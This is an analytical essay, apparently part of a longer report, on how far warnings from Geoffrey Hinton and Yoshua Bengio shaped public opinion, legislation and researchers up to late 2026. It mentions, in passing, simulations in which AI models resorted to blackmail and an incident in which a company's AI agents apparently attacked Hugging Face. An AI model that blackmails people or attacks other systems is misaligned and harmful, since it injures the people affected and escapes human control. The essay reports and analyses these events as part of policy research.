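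But Soares is not one of the pioneers, so the event does not test the effect of their fame. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its average estimate before the talk was already three times that of the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. There was no control group, some people may have raised their estimates to be polite, and Soares was measuring the success of his own talk. The paper acknowledges most of these limits. The Munk Debate produced a small net shift the other way, though its voting was even less reliable.

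A more careful study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), used coverage of Hinton's resignation but apparently did not test its effect. The researchers paid 900 Americans without a computing background to read packets of articles, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. One packet included excerpts from Metz's *New York Times* article of 1 May 2023, and one test question for its readers was how Hinton consoled himself about his role.

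However, the study tested whether describing language models and recommendation systems in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", changes readers' views, and it found little or no immediate effect. It did not vary anything about Hinton. Hou and colleagues put Metz's article in a separate "Doomsday" packet to check that a single session of reading could change opinions at all. The packet also contained an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety and an Anthropic report on AI models that resorted to blackmail in simulations, so any effect cannot be attributed to Metz's article alone.

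The 97 people who read the Doomsday packet came away with a worse opinion of AI's impact on society and less faith in safety testing. Both shifts were about a third of a point or more on a five-step scale, and the evidence for them was strong. On loss of control, the subject closest to the pioneers' warning, Hou and colleagues called the result inconclusive. The raw averages show why a control group is so useful:

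| Packet | Worry about loss of control, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human terms | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, neutral terms | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human terms | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral terms | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Worry fell in every group, even among people who had just read about blackmail and extinction, probably because the questions changed. Before reading, participants considered fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they considered harsher ones, such as that people might be unable to turn advanced AI off, and fewer people agree with harsh statements whatever they have read.

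All five groups faced the same change of questions, so the fair comparison is between groups. Worry fell by 0.15 to 0.61 of a point less among the Doomsday readers than in the other groups. This suggests that the alarming articles did raise fear of losing control, although the Doomsday group was the smallest. Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison. They looked only at the change within the Doomsday group, where the harder questions would have hidden most of the effect.

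This fits the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which had proper control groups. In them, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Together, these studies make it quite likely that warnings increase readers' worry, at least for a few minutes. None of them varied who gave the warning, so they can't show whether it matters that the warner is a godfather of AI.

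### Worry and action

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

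Each participant saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. This method forces people to choose, whereas ordinary ratings let them call everything important. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, the age group that ranked them highest.

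The result is a ranking, so it shows only that people found other messages more compelling than those about extinction, which may still have had an effect. The three extinction messages are also a small sample, and none of the scores isolates a message from Hinton or Bengio. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants campaigners to talk about jobs and children, and the paper argues for that strategy at length before it presents the test.

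It also looks at internet searches, which are the closest thing to a continuous record across May 2023. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Services that publish search trends usually scale them to the busiest moment, so a modest rise in May 2023 could be invisible next to a later peak. Few people search for the phrase "AI extinction", either. Still, if Hinton's resignation had led a large part of the public to look for ways to regulate AI, the search data would probably show some trace of it.

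Trippenbach and colleagues think the explanation is partly psychological. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond best to dangers they can connect with their own lives. They can imagine losing a job but have no memory of anything like an AI takeover. This seems plausible, but the message test did not cover these causes, and fear of nuclear war once moved millions of people to march. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in the 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered bombed cities. If they are right, an event like the attack on Hugging Face may do more to persuade the public than any warning.

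### The polls of 2026

In spring 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, fears about AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears for the first time, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh. Other researchers had warned about AI's effects on politics and work well before Hinton did, so this rise is hardly evidence that warnings about extinction influenced the public.

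Several pollsters did ask about extinction that autumn, and their results vary enormously:

| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17 per cent |
| | There is a significant risk | 20 per cent |
| | There is a moderate risk | 26 per cent |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 38 per cent |
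| | Somewhat concerned | 35 per cent |
| ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos, October | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33 per cent |

Headlines can therefore report 17, 33, 63 or 73 per cent. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* adds up all three of Politico's levels of risk. But the most comparable figures are fairly close. In the Politico poll, 37 per cent see at least a significant risk (17 plus 20 per cent), compared with Quinnipiac's 38 per cent who are very concerned and the 33 per cent who see a high risk. About a third of Americans appear to take the danger as seriously as Hinton does.

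Even so, Americans worry more about other AI risks than about extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 per cent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports more concern about human misuse, though most people were worried about both. Hinton would agree about the short term, since he attributes all of its risks to misuse.

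The Politico poll began the day after Dario Amodei called for slower development and within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) connects the public's fears with these warnings from inside the company. Politico polled only once, so its results show what people thought just after the warnings but not whether the warnings had changed their views. Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September, and both times a little over half of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, even though an AI company's agents had attacked another firm in between. General opinions of AI evidently change slowly. The Observatory found a sharp rise in concern over the same period, but it asks about extinction, and its sample is small and leans liberal.

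The warnings alone do not easily explain the growing split between liberals and conservatives. In 2023 the two groups were about equally worried that AI would end humanity. Both have since had access to the same interviews with Hinton and Bengio, but concern rose by 19 points among liberals and did not rise among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the Politico poll, by contrast, 17 per cent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

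President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and people often adopt the views of politicians they trust on unfamiliar issues. Conservatives may therefore have discounted the scientists, while some liberals may have grown more worried because Trump was not. The YouGov figures cannot show which of these happened, but they suggest that by 2026 Americans' responses to a warning depended a good deal on their politics, no matter who gave it.

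## Effects on governments and fellow researchers

Many politicians heard these warnings directly by inviting Hinton and Bengio to speak to them. But hearing from a scientist may not change what a government does.

People who give warnings have access if they are heard, and influence if someone decides differently because of the warning. If an engineer warns a council about a bridge in May and the council repairs it in June, she has had access, but she has had influence only if the council hadn't already approved the money in April.

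In May 2024 Hinton told the BBC that people in Downing Street had consulted him, and that he had advised them to introduce a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he expected AI to take many jobs. No British government has introduced one.

No one can observe how 2023 would have gone without the warnings, so the evidence of their influence has to be indirect. One sign is a law containing an idea that hardly anyone but the pioneers had proposed. Another is officials saying who persuaded them, although politicians tend to credit famous people for policies they already wanted. A decision made before a warning, however, can't be its result. What governments did without hearing from the pioneers also suggests what they would have done anyway.

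### Washington in 2023

In June 2023, President Biden met a group of AI experts in San Francisco that included Joy Buolamwini, who had studied errors in facial recognition, and Fei-Fei Li, but not Hinton or Bengio. That October he signed an executive order that addressed discrimination and required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had also watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which an AI runs out of control, and had found plenty more to worry about. This anecdote is weak evidence that the film shaped policy, and much of the testimony for the pioneers' influence is no stronger. Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

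Bengio testified to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, alongside Dario Amodei and Stuart Russell. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), has the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, introducing him as "one of the godfathers of AI". Bengio asked for three things:

- **Rules:** licences for developers, independent audits, and limits on systems whose risks are unacceptable.
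- **Safety research:** at least as much money as the world spends on making AI more capable.
- **Countermeasures:** research on defending society against rogue AI, in several highly secure laboratories under international oversight.

Bengio's first request doesn't show whether he influenced the senators, because Blumenthal listed licences and outside audits before any witness had spoken, and Sam Altman had suggested licensing to the same subcommittee in May. The third request, for research on countermeasures against AI that is out of control, is better evidence because few other people were proposing it. Blumenthal had read the witnesses' written testimony, and he said in his opening remarks that a new agency should invest in this research. He may well have got the idea from Bengio. But the one-page framework for legislation that he and the senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published that September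 included licensing and left out the countermeasures.

The same record shows much more clearly that other people influenced lawmakers. Witnesses at earlier hearings had said that AI companies should not be protected by Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had introduced a bill "based on that feedback". Congress did not pass it. Nobody in the opening statements credits Hinton or Bengio so directly.

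Bengio also told the senators that one immediate step would be to stop companies from releasing the weights of large models. A year later the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency studied the question and advised against restricting such releases for the time being.

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) states that recent advances had led many top researchers, "including us three" (himself, Hinton and LeCun), to revise their estimates of when AI would reach human level. At the hearing, he said only "including myself". LeCun could have shortened his estimate without becoming more worried, but a senator who read the written sentence quickly might have thought that all three laureates shared Bengio's worry.

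LeCun testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*), so Congress heard from both sides of the dispute within two months.

In December 2023 Bengio took part in a private forum on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", one of several on AI held by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. To convey the pace of change, Bengio (2023) pointed out in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. Such a forum would have been hard to imagine a year earlier. Yet the plan that Schumer's group published in May 2024 was most specific about money for innovation, at least 32 billion dollars a year, and left most of the rules to committees. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, said after the 2026 elections that there was "a perception that we haven't done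 anything", WFTV reports.

### Bletchley and the international report

Britain's government set aside 100 million pounds for a taskforce on advanced AI models on 24 April 2023, a week before Hinton's departure from Google became public. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced the AI safety summit in early June, a week after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in September. Sunak quoted it in a speech in October, and added that people need not lose sleep over the danger yet.

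This is good evidence that two leaders took their wording from the statement. It is weaker evidence that Hinton and Bengio influenced them, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed, and Sunak had met all three in May. That meeting alone might have led him to hold a summit. The pioneers' influence on Bletchley is plausible, but no public document establishes it.

Yoshua Bengio joined the advisory board of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023. At the AI Safety Summit that November, which 28 countries and the European Union attended, the British government chose him to lead an international report on AI safety. The first full edition, published in January 2025, drew on 96 experts, including members nominated by 30 countries.

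As chairman, Bengio had less freedom than a campaigner. The report sets out evidence and does not recommend policies. It records that some experts find loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others think it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Bengio's own opinions are easier to find on his website. The report is valuable because it gives officials from many countries a common account of the evidence, including the disagreements.

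Less than two weeks after the experts' report was published, governments met again, this time in Paris. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told them he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, though Britain complained that it said too little about national security and global governance.

Bengio had more direct influence over policy in Europe. In 2024 the European Commission appointed him to chair one of the groups drafting a code of practice for companies that build the largest models. The code came out in July 2025, and its safety chapter lists loss of control among the risks these companies must assess. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta, where LeCun then worked, refused.

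Bengio's influence here is well documented because he helped to write the rules, but he did not choose their subject. The law that the code puts into practice already mentioned problems of control and alignment, and European ministers had proposed extending it to general-purpose AI by December 2022, before either man had sounded the alarm. China published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, also before Hinton left Google. Governments would clearly have regulated AI without the pioneers, though perhaps with less attention to machines that escape control.

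### California's SB 1047

The California bill that Fei-Fei Li opposed, SB 1047, is the best test of how much an endorsement from the warners matters. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and answer to the state's attorney general if their negligence led to a catastrophe such as mass deaths.

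In August 2024, Hinton and Bengio joined Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig in urging the adoption of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, which they called the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The legislature passed it at the end of that month. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress from the governor's party opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. Twelve days earlier, he had told a technology conference that he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones.

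The warners had Newsom's attention, but he vetoed SB 1047. He turned to Li and two other academics for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and the first plausibly made the second possible. But the warners at most helped a campaign that others had started, because Wiener had introduced SB 1047 months before the August letter, with the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety as a sponsor.

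### After the Nobel Prize

In his short speech at the Nobel banquet in December 2024, Hinton warned the guests, including the Swedish royal family, about digital beings more intelligent than humans. The prize brought him larger audiences, but decisions that it changed are harder to identify.

Hinton may have helped to keep OpenAI under the control of its non-profit. In April 2025 he signed an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company from ending that control. Less than two weeks later OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, saying it had listened to civic leaders and talked with the two attorneys general. The timing and OpenAI's explanation are both consistent with the letter having had an effect. However, the letter had dozens of signatories, including former OpenAI employees, and the attorneys general had been examining the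 plan for months. Hinton's signature probably helped to get the letter noticed, but OpenAI probably changed its plan because the officials had the power to block it.

Both men signed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, a call for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, to Susan Rice, formerly Barack Obama's national security adviser. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

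The bill's wording differs from the statement's, so it is not documentary evidence that the statement influenced the bill. The statement's ban would end once its conditions were met, whereas the bill's is permanent. According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), the bill also pauses systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process exists, and provides for up to 20 years in prison. The European Union uses the same threshold to identify its riskiest models.

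The sponsors' definition is also much broader than the usual one, covering any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance", according to the summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Hinton said in October that today's systems may already be more intelligent than people. If they are, the bill would ban products already on sale.

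Geoffrey Hinton spoke to state legislators at their annual national conference in Chicago in July 2026. He told them that companies like to describe innovation as the accelerator and regulation as the brake, but that "regulation is the steering wheel" (SlashGear, *Engineer Who Helped Create AI Says 'We're Toast'*). Paul Cutler, a Republican from Utah, led the conversation before a packed ballroom (Hendrix, 2026, *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers*).

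State legislatures were already acting on AI before his talk. They had passed 150 AI-related bills in 2025 and were considering more than 1,500 in 2026, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026). One Delaware state senator attended the talk, but his legislature had finished its session four weeks earlier, so any effect on him will show in what he proposes in 2027.

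### Congress after the attack on Hugging Face

On 16 September 2026 Sanders held a closed briefing at the Capitol for members of both parties. The speakers, announced six days earlier in Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026), were Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, and that AI was now designing better AI (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026).

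The fullest account of Hinton's closed briefing on Capitol Hill is *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, which drew on NBC News. Nearly everyone who came was a Democrat. The one Republican, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, said that even a 1 per cent chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would be serious, but that Congress wasn't ready to attempt a worldwide solution. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, thought there were only a few minutes left in which to gain meaningful control of AI agents. HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) notes that the event produced no transcript or sworn testimony because it was a briefing, not a hearing, so the public knows only what the participants chose to repeat.

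The members who were most alarmed after the briefing may have been alarmed before it. Sanders had already announced his bill on 3 September, so the briefing cannot have caused it. But he had appeared with Hinton at a public event in November 2025 and may have been persuaded then or earlier.

The stated reasons for the main proposals of that summer suggest what moved Congress most:

| Proposal | Date | What prompted it, according to sponsors or reports |
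|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | The Hugging Face attack |
| Ban on superintelligence | 3 September | Experts' warnings; Sanders later named Hinton and Bengio |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 9 September | The Hugging Face attack |
| Revived bill on catastrophic risk | Talks resumed by September | Renewed interest after the Hugging Face attack |

At the hearing in July 2023, Russell asked senators to require a kill switch that would operate if a system broke into other computers. Almost exactly three years later, two members of the House introduced a bill to require a means of shutdown, three days after OpenAI recognised that its agents had probably attacked another company. Russell's testimony had put the idea in front of Congress, but the incident led to the bill. SBS reports that Kennedy tried to rush a similar bill of his own through the Senate and that Rand Paul, a Republican from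 Kentucky, blocked it. An automatic summary above HuffPost Greece's article wrongly describes Paul as objecting to a proposal of Hinton's, which could give readers a false impression of Hinton's influence.

Warnings from company leaders also drew responses from politicians. After Amodei and others called for a slowdown on 12 September, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said that "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping". Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania called the industry leaders' remarks a flashing red light, according to *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* (2026), a CNBC story republished by Formosa Deportiva. Both men were referring to company leaders, although Hinton had been saying much the same for three years.

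Sanders is the clearest example of a politician who credits the pioneers. In a Senate speech on 2 December he told colleagues, "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts", and then quoted Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Elon Musk, in that order (Hindustan Times, *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*). He had complained for years about AI's effects on jobs, children and the power of the rich, and wanted regulation independently of Hinton. But he relies on scientists for his demand to ban superintelligence, so it is reasonable to accept that Hinton and Bengio influenced his bill. The bill was still in committee when he spoke.

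### The resistance

Trump made his "hoax" remark on 14 September, when he dismissed the calls for a slowdown. WLRN reported that he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Whatever its merit against Amodei or Altman, this argument doesn't apply to Hinton, who doesn't run an AI company. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that emergency legislation would make the United States lose the race with China.

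On the morning of Hinton's briefing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut". The House was about to leave Washington, and a prediction that Congress has a year has little influence on members who face an election in seven weeks.

The attack on Hinton by name came mainly from industry, specifically from Jensen Huang. Mark Warner, a Democrat who had chaired the hearing at which LeCun testified, was more polite and in a way more damaging. On the day of the briefing, he told Reuters that talk of human extinction was "over the top", but also asked Congress to pass AI safety standards by the end of the year (reported in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*). He worried about swarms of agents taking over a bank, a water system or a hospital. His position shows that a politician can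 want much of what the researchers warning about AI want while rejecting their main reason for it, so a future safety law won't by itself prove that they persuaded anyone.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Much of this concern was separate from the pioneers' warnings. Landes notes that the local votes on data centres were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure.

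### Why scientists signed

Only one study asked researchers why they had joined a public warning. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to 143 early signatories of the March 2023 pause letter. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 of the signatories.

Almost none of them expected a pause. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter he had signed. Most worried about disinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies, not the apocalypse the letter warned of. This supports Weiss-Blatt's complaint that many signatories had other concerns.

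None of those quoted gives Hinton or Bengio as a reason for signing the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University comes closest. He thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but knew that "given the main signatories" the letter could make an impact. The famous names attracted him because they would bring publicity, and they had not changed his mind about AI. Andrew Barto, who would later win the Turing Award himself, explained his worry about badly specified goals by referring to Norbert Wiener, who had died in 1964.

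The study is small, and Struckman and Kupiec warn that it has not been peer-reviewed and that its sample is biased. They did most of their interviews in late April 2023, before Hinton left Google, so the study cannot measure the effect of his resignation.

The AI Impacts surveys provide limited evidence of how the warnings affected researchers. The 2023 survey took place in October, after both men had spent months in the news. Researchers expected human-level AI sooner than they had in 2022, but ChatGPT alone could explain that. The warnings were mainly about the danger of AI, and the median answer to a question about that danger was the same in both surveys. Some researchers may have become more worried while others became less so, and many may have picked round numbers, but a large shift in the field towards the two men's view would have shown up in the results.

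The next prominent warning from inside the industry was *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by AI company staff in July 2026. People who work on the systems every day have their own reasons to worry, and the signatures don't show whether Hinton or Bengio added to those worries. Someone would have to ask, as the two students did. The paper that Hinton and Bengio wrote with laboratory scientists in September 2026 is firmer evidence of agreement, because co-authors have to settle on a text. But the scientists may have influenced Hinton and Bengio rather than the reverse, since laboratory scientists see new models before professors do.

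Bengio's letter of October 2026, which urged researchers to leave the leading companies, could provide a proper test of his influence on them. If his former students leave the companies over the next year or two at a noticeably higher rate than similar researchers who trained elsewhere, and say the letter was a reason, he will have influenced some of the people whose work he most wants to stop.
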